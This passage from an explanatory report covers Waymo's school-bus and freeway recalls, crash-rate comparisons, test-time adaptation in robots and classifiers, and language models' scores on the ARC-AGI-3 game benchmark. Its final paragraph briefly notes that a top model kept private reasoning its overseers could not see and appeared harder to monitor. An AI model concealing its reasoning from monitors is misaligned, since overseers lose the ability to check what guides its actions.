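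The car therefore had the right facts and the right rule about school buses, but gave priority to a different rule. Engineers who tested each part separately could easily have missed this, since the rule was old and the new predictions may well have been better on average. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

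The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said its updates would solve the problem. The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure they would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed that by then its cars handled these situations better than human drivers.

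On 12 January 2026, shortly before eight in the morning, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus for a different reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence from video. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then queried remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

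The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car stopped correctly and then acted on false information from a person. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant was wrong. Assistants are prone to the out-of-the-loop problem, since they join mid-scene and know only what the car sends. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point about people, but the assistant's answer was still wrong.

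Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters reported, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the remedy was complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's another six.

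Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software correction, but that period was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and NHTSA's query came almost a year after it. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the next twelve, 60% would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters. NHTSA kept the actual total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. The same article quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March.

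The incidents establish that the correction was incomplete. Koopman had concluded the same months earlier in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The incidents don't yet show whether the original fault survived or other faults, such as wrong answers from assistants, replaced it, and the two cases would need different remedies.

### Seven cars through the same cones

A fleet's mistakes can also repeat within hours. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. In six similar events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs for closed ramps. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the behaviour to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

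Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same error independently on one day at the same kind of closure, but cars with the same software will tend to make it whenever they meet the same conditions. Shared software also makes repairs quick, and every driverless Waymo had the new version by 29 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be in one.

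The repair evidently didn't cover everything. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department pointed to three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and one that had tried to pass a police car slowing traffic. Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

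### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's injury record looks much better than these failures might suggest. In December 2025 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

The figure matches a 2025 study in which Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They counted every Waymo crash that met the definition, whoever caused it.

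The difficult part is estimating how often human drivers would have crashed. Kusano's team used police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. They then applied importance weighting, so that the human crash rate counted for more in places where Waymo drives more, such as busy downtown streets.

The researchers also adjusted for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they multiplied the human crash rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the 92% reduction would shrink to about 88%, so doubts about reporting are unlikely to eliminate the advantage.

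Insurance data show a similar pattern. In a 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the company's cars had two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Insurance claims depend on who was liable, so this comparison has different weaknesses from one based on police reports. However, Waymo staff took part in both studies, and much of the data came from the company.

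The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or on the phone, and cars without modern emergency braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo compared its car with an attentive driver after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its model. This is the right kind of comparison, but the result depends on when the model driver is assumed to first see the child and how quickly they are assumed to react.

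Weather also biases the comparison. When Waymo suspends service for a storm, its cars add no miles or crashes, while people keep driving and their crashes count towards the human rate. A fairer comparison would exclude those hours for both. The effect is probably small in cities where storms are rare, but it would grow if suspensions became frequent. The study also provides little evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles.

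Crash rates and the recalls measure different things. A car that passes a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate. Averages per mile also don't show whether a thousand separate errors happened over a year or in one evening, although a city can cope far more easily when they are spread out. Waymo's cars could well be much safer than human drivers on a typical day and much worse than them in a blackout.

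### Rehearsing rare events

A fleet that drives two million miles a week meets a once-in-ten-million-mile situation about every five weeks, which is too rarely to train on. Developers therefore simulate such situations. In February 2026 Waymo described a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the street layout or the car's actions. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street.

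Simulation should help most with failures like the school bus fault. Once engineers know that the software may classify a waiting car as blocking the bus, they can generate thousands of variations and test every new release against them. Running the whole set before a release that changes the car's predictions might have caught the fault in August 2025.

Simulation helps less when nobody has decided what the car should do. A realistic simulated flood tests whether the car detects water, which the San Antonio car did. To correct its response, engineers would have to specify when and where the car should stop, and what it should do if there is traffic behind. The simulated water may also look right without dragging on the wheels as real water would. Simulating one car at a time would not reproduce the problems during the blackout, which arose because hundreds of cars shared a street network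 and a limited staff.

Developers are also trying models that reason about a scene before they choose a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, writes a short explanation linking the scene to its planned action, such as that it is slowing because a cyclist is moving around a parked van. On difficult scenes, its planned path was up to 12% more accurate than the path from a version that gave no explanation, with accuracy measured as closeness to a human driver's recorded path. It took 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. Closeness to the human's path is a useful measure of planning, but a car can stay close to that path for most of a scene and still make a dangerous mistake at the end.

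Waymo has described a similar arrangement in its software. A fast component handles ordinary driving, and a slower one based on Google's Gemini models interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. Such a model might recognize that a bus with its stop arm out isn't waiting for the car to move out of its way. It might also answer some of the questions that cars now send to people, which would shorten the queue in a blackout. The car in Austin on 12 January had already stopped and sent the right question to the assistant in Michigan. Before replacing the assistant with a model, Waymo would need to know how often each answers that question incorrectly.

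## Machines that adapt while they run, 2015 to December 2026

Waymo needed eight weeks to install a correction in its cars after it learned of the first school bus incident, but some machines can correct themselves in seconds. Engineers use the term test-time adaptation for changes that a trained system makes to itself or its working notes during use. Robots usually adapt by choosing among stored behaviours or adjusting a few numbers. By 2026 language models could adapt by taking notes on games whose rules nobody had explained to them.

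### A robot with a missing leg

In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret published a method that let a damaged six-legged robot walk again in under two minutes. Beforehand, a program spent about two weeks trying some 40 million gaits on a simulation of the undamaged robot. It kept the fastest gait it found for each style of walking, defined by the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Five possible shares for each of six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 styles, and the program found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

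When the robot is damaged, it tries the gait with the best predicted speed, measures how fast it actually moves and revises its predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, ignoring measurement noise, the rule is

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed),

where k is 1 for the gait it tried and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.29 for B and 0.25 for C. With a leg missing, the robot tries A and manages only 0.10, which is 0.20 too slow. B is much like A (k = 0.9), so its prediction falls by 0.18 to 0.11. C uses the legs differently (k = 0.1), so its prediction falls by only 0.02 to 0.23. The robot tries C next and skips B and every other gait that resembles A. It also gives a small bonus to gaits it is unsure about, and stops when a gait it has measured reaches 90% of the best speed it predicts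 for any gait.

Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in five ways, including by removing legs. The robot found gaits that were three to seven times as fast as its standard gait was with the same damage.

The robot only had to measure its own speed, and it never worked out what was broken. It didn't need a model of each part, as Remote Agent, the program on Deep Space 1, did to diagnose a fault. It could therefore recover from damage that nobody had listed, as long as some gait in the map still worked. It also had to be somewhere a few bad trials would do no harm, such as a laboratory floor rather than a cliff path.

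### Inferring the ground and the wind

Rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, avoids separate trials by using the robot's ordinary movements as evidence. They trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation, where it is known how slippery the ground is, how much the robot is carrying and how strong its motors are. One network compressed this information into eight numbers, and another learned to walk with those numbers as input.

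Nobody can give a real robot those eight numbers, so the researchers trained a third network to estimate them from the last half-second of movements and motor commands. For instance, if the legs move further than the commands should have moved them, the ground may be slippery. On the robot, this network updates its estimate about ten times a second, while the walking network sends commands a hundred times a second. Neither network changes as the robot walks.

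In the trials, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of attempts and over piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although the simulation had contained no stairs or sinking ground. But it had no camera, so it could detect ice only by starting to slip.

Wind is harder to simulate, so Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues used real flights to train Neural-Fly, a drone controller they published in 2022. It approximates the force of the wind as

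f ≈ φ(x) · a,

where x is the drone's motion, φ is a set of patterns that a network learned beforehand, and a is a short list of coefficients for the present wind. The controller updates only a during flight. In a simplified case with one pattern, suppose φ is 2 newtons in the drone's present motion and the drone measures a push of 3 newtons. The coefficient must be 1.5. If the drone is about to turn and φ will then be 4 newtons, the controller can prepare for a push of 6 newtons before feeling it.

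The network learned its patterns from 12 minutes of flight in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, and the drone then flew in winds of up to 12.1. Its deviations from the planned path were 2.5 to 4 times smaller than those of comparable adaptive controllers. The researchers proved that the deviation shrinks to within a limit, but the limit depends on how well the learned patterns can represent the wind, and they might not represent the effects of a broken propeller.

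LocoFormer, a newer system that Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal described in 2025, was trained on a huge variety of simulated robots and can control legged and wheeled robots that were not in its training. Its memory spans several attempts instead of half a second, so after an early fall it can change how the robot walks on the next attempt.

### Classifiers that train on their own answers

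A walking robot finds out almost immediately whether an adjustment has worked. An image classifier gets no such signal, because nobody tells it the right answer. Tent, a method from 2020 by Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues, uses the classifier's own confidence instead. It measures the entropy of the classifier's probabilities,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ),

which is high when they are spread over many categories. With two categories, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an entropy of 0.67, and 90% and 10% give 0.33. As each batch of images arrives, Tent adjusts the network slightly to lower the average entropy. It changes only the numbers that rescale and shift the network's internal signals, which are less than 1% of the total.

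Tent reduced the error rate to 44.0% on ImageNet-C, the photographs with added blur, noise and fog. When the average and spread of the internal signals were recalculated from the new images without lowering the entropy, the error rate was 49.9%. Tent probably helps because most answers are right to begin with. All the images share the adjusted numbers, so a change that strengthens many right answers can also correct some that were narrowly wrong.

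It can also strengthen wrong ones. With two categories, let s be the logit for "pedestrian" minus the logit for "cyclist", and p the resulting probability of "pedestrian". The slope of the entropy is −s × p(1 − p), so a small step that lowers the entropy of one image moves s in proportion to

s × p(1 − p).

This always has the same sign as s. If the network rates "cyclist" as the more likely label, the step raises that probability further, whether or not the person has a bicycle. The entropy is lowest when the network is certain of every answer, and it can reach that point by giving every image the same label.

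In 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested networks that adapt while they run on a very long series of images whose faults changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods they tried, including some designed to prevent such a decline, eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. Letting the network adapt but restoring the original every 1,000 steps did as well as or better than these methods. A reset also erases whatever the network has correctly learned about present conditions, so its timing is a compromise between keeping that learning and preventing the decline.

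Adaptation is safer when the new data include correct answers. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a set from 2019, gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In 2024, competitors retrained networks on these solved pairs during the test and reached 53.5% on the set's private puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which reports this score, introduced a test without solved examples.

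### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press up to five keys, click a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The system prompt for AI models reveals only that they are playing a game and should try to win.

The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". They assume only what the designers call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes clears it. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. If they found one, the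 games were probably too similar.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 more are for a competition. Both private sets are harder than the public one and use largely different mechanics.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two of them finished every level. On this basis the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

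The human baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the middle person among those who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. If the baseline is h and an AI agent takes a actions, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The limit stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115% in its text, but its formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%.

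Later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels, scored by the formula:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 132% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The weighted average is 44%. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, or 67%, so an agent can't make up for an unfinished level by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

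Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent could score 7.8% by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, or by finishing very few levels efficiently. The 100% baseline is also a high standard, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

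### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.50%. The table gives later results. Those for September come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for December come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the provider adapter lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next.

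| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Competitors who had to work offline on limited hardware also did well. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. A year earlier, it had won a preview on three hidden games with 12.58%. Its preview program learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried as many of those as possible.

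### Right about the move, wrong about the game

The early failures are informative because ARC Prize recorded the models' reasoning as well as their moves. Its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, covers 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding agents compared the traces with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked their findings.

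Most often, a model correctly observed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%. In Endsley's terms, it failed at comprehension (Level 2) despite adequate perception (Level 1).

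Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It assumed from a visual resemblance that the whole game worked like Breakout, and spent its moves testing that assumption.

Winning a level could make the error worse. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. Acting on that assumption was enough to win the level. The next level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. As with Tent, later answers were based on a wrong one, but here a real success had appeared to confirm it.

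### What the model could remember

Some of the confusion came from the harness. In July, OpenAI found that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model was left with only its past moves and the short notes that went with them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves.

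OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and when the record grew too long, it replaced the older part with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed to the score. It had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested, but the foundation's own tests soon supported its finding.

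In September the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before a move. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, they ranged from 96.7%, at the setting with no extra reasoning, to 99.9%. For this model, keeping its earlier reasoning mattered far more than reasoning longer before each move.

With the standard harness, the "low" setting scored lowest, at 17.5%, while "none" scored 35.2%. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

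The foundation publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do. A company choosing a model for real work will care more about the other score, since its engineers can leave the memory on.

The model still has to be able to use its memory. Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with its reasoning preserved, while Astra scored 62.7% on the private games without having its reasoning preserved.

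### Astra's notes and tools

Astra's notes attracted attention because they looked like algebra. In a game with arms that extend and rotate, Astra used one line to record the level, the direction of the hub and the length of each arm. It wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of an arm. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize said Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

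In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another for combat and a third for the guards' patrols. A fourth compared predictions with what happened in the game. Livingstone, the diagnosis program on Deep Space 1, made the same kind of comparison, but people had written its model in advance.

With its reasoning preserved and set to maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out the mechanics. The foundation had expected that even a successful AI would need to explore more than people do.

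The count covers only moves in the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, while a tester in San Francisco had about 20 minutes per game and no notepad. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The move counts show that Astra needed less experience of a new game than the median successful player, but they don't measure speed or cost.

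### What a perfect score leaves out

No model had seen the private games before, and a random player would get almost nowhere in them, so a score near 100% is strong evidence that the model can discover rules by experiment. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, since the format is public. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used their usual numbering of colours without being told it. Such training would explain part of the rise in scores, but the model would still have to work out the rules of each new game.

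The games are much simpler than a street or a warehouse, as ARC Prize acknowledges. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Each has a fixed goal that was designed to be reachable. Nothing moves until the player acts, and a player can usually test a theory in a few actions, whereas a robotaxi can't safely test the depth of floodwater by driving into it. The models also receive each picture as text, so the games hardly test visual perception, the source of most errors on Humanity's First Exam.

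The player also knows from the start that the rules are unknown. Airline pilots did much better when they knew a stall was coming, and ARC-AGI-3 is closer to an expected stall than to a surprise one. Later levels add new mechanics, but the start of a new level is a sign that the rules may change. A version of ARC-AGI-3 that reversed two keys mid-level without warning, in the style of DARPA's SAIL-ON trials, would show how quickly a model like Astra abandons a theory that has been working.

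### Does anyone have to build in the explicit model?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether learning from data is enough, and the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that it isn't. Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, the method used to find the earlier of Remote Agent's two timing errors. He calls the expectation that reasoning will emerge from larger models a "technically unfounded gamble". He wants engineers to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works on explicit facts and rules, and to build agents around a long-term memory of such facts and rules.

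Sifakis also thinks that even a good model of the world is not enough. An agent can use such a model to predict what may happen, but it also needs a way to decide which outcome to prefer and what to do when goals conflict. A car, for example, has to complete the goal of reaching its destination while also meeting the ongoing goal of avoiding collisions. Waymo's school bus fault, in which the car gave priority to the wrong rule, fits this argument quite well.

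Astra's results count against the first part of his argument, because the model produced the rules of the games and a notation for them without being given either. The results have little bearing on the second part, because each level has one goal and a player never has to weigh winning against somebody's safety.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, saw the same results as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's model was now creating and manipulating such models itself. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also noted that outsiders knew little about how Astra worked, so they couldn't tell how much of this ability came from scale and how much from something its engineers added.

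The later results answer part of Marcus's question. Astra's scores barely depended on the reasoning setting when its memory was intact, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, and a model from another company reached 97.5%. The ability is therefore robust across dozens of unfamiliar games, but less robust to losing information. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops by 30 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. Marcus's doubt about open-ended tasks remains, because closed games can't resolve it. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints about faults in the same model.

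Some researchers have tried requiring systems to build an explicit model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that has a language model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 95.35% with Schema. The procedure somewhat inflates the gain, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher setting and kept the better result. They also reported the scores themselves and had access to the public games while they worked.

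Other harnesses get similar scores without such a program. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that in the research behind its harness, a searchable log of past moves did about as well as Schema with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. The model looks up the moves it needs instead of maintaining a complete theory. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had a compressed open model keep files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. The model scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours, and its weights did not change in response to the test games.

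Evidence from the older puzzles favours combining the two approaches. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a solver for ARC-AGI-2 that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. This was still far below the best entry, which had reached 91.25% by December 2026.

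These results are good evidence that explicit, checkable records help an agent in an unfamiliar setting. They do little to show that engineers must build a separate symbolic component, since a capable model given memory and the ability to run code will often write its own. It is also unclear how much Astra relied on the notes that people found so striking, because in the harness where it did best, it carried forward reasoning that the foundation couldn't see. An experimenter could test this by changing one line of the notes, for example to say that an arm is longer than it is. If Astra's next moves fitted the false length, the notes would be guiding its play. If it still played correctly, the notes might do little more than summarize reasoning that happens elsewhere.

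### Why adaptation is hard to certify

Regulators normally approve one version of a machine. If the machine then changes itself in flight or on the road, it may become a version that nobody has tested. The European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning avoided this problem by covering only systems that stop learning before approval.

Demonstrating safety by testing is difficult even for a system that never changes. Sifakis writes that safety-critical systems are usually required to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours, and judges that AI components alone can't guarantee this. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, by the same formula that gave 275 million miles for robotaxis. That is 34,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a thousand identical ones. Machines that adapt don't stay identical,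 so an hour of safe operation by one is weaker evidence about the others.

The difficulty depends largely on how much can change. Engineers could in principle simulate all 13,000 gaits in Cully's map, or test a walking controller over the whole range of its eight numbers. Neural-Fly has a proof that holds as long as its learned patterns can represent the forces on the drone. Tent can change thousands of numbers in combinations that nobody has examined, and a language model's notes can contain anything that can be written down.

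Limiting the changes an adaptive system makes isn't enough if the signal driving them is wrong. During Adams's final dive, for example, the gain of the X-15's adaptive controller stayed too high. A Simplex design can contain some of these errors, but only if its monitor uses measurements that the adaptation can't alter.

Regulators can also approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan that states which parts of an AI system may change, how the company will test each change and what effects it expects. This suits a company that updates its software every few months, but it is less suited to a controller that changes ten times a second. A plan for such a controller would have to limit how it adapts instead of requiring a test of each change.

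After an accident, investigators would also need to know what the machine had learned by that moment. A robot can easily log eight numbers and the movements behind them. A language model's notes are longer but still readable, though they help only if they reflect what guides its actions. In Astra's best runs, some of what it kept between moves was private reasoning, and Marcus noted early signs that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.
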